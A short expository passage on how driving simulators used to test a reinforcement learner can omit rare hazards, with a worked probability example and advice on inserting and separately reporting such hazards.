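Simulators can also lack the hazards that matter most. SRATRL's learner crashed far more often once recorded traffic replaced the simulated drivers. If a hazard appears in only one simulated episode in 10,000, a test of 300 episodes has only a 3% chance of including it. The designer can insert such hazards deliberately and report those results separately so they don't distort the overall failure rate. Running more episodes won't show how the learner responds to a hazard that nobody thought to simulate.
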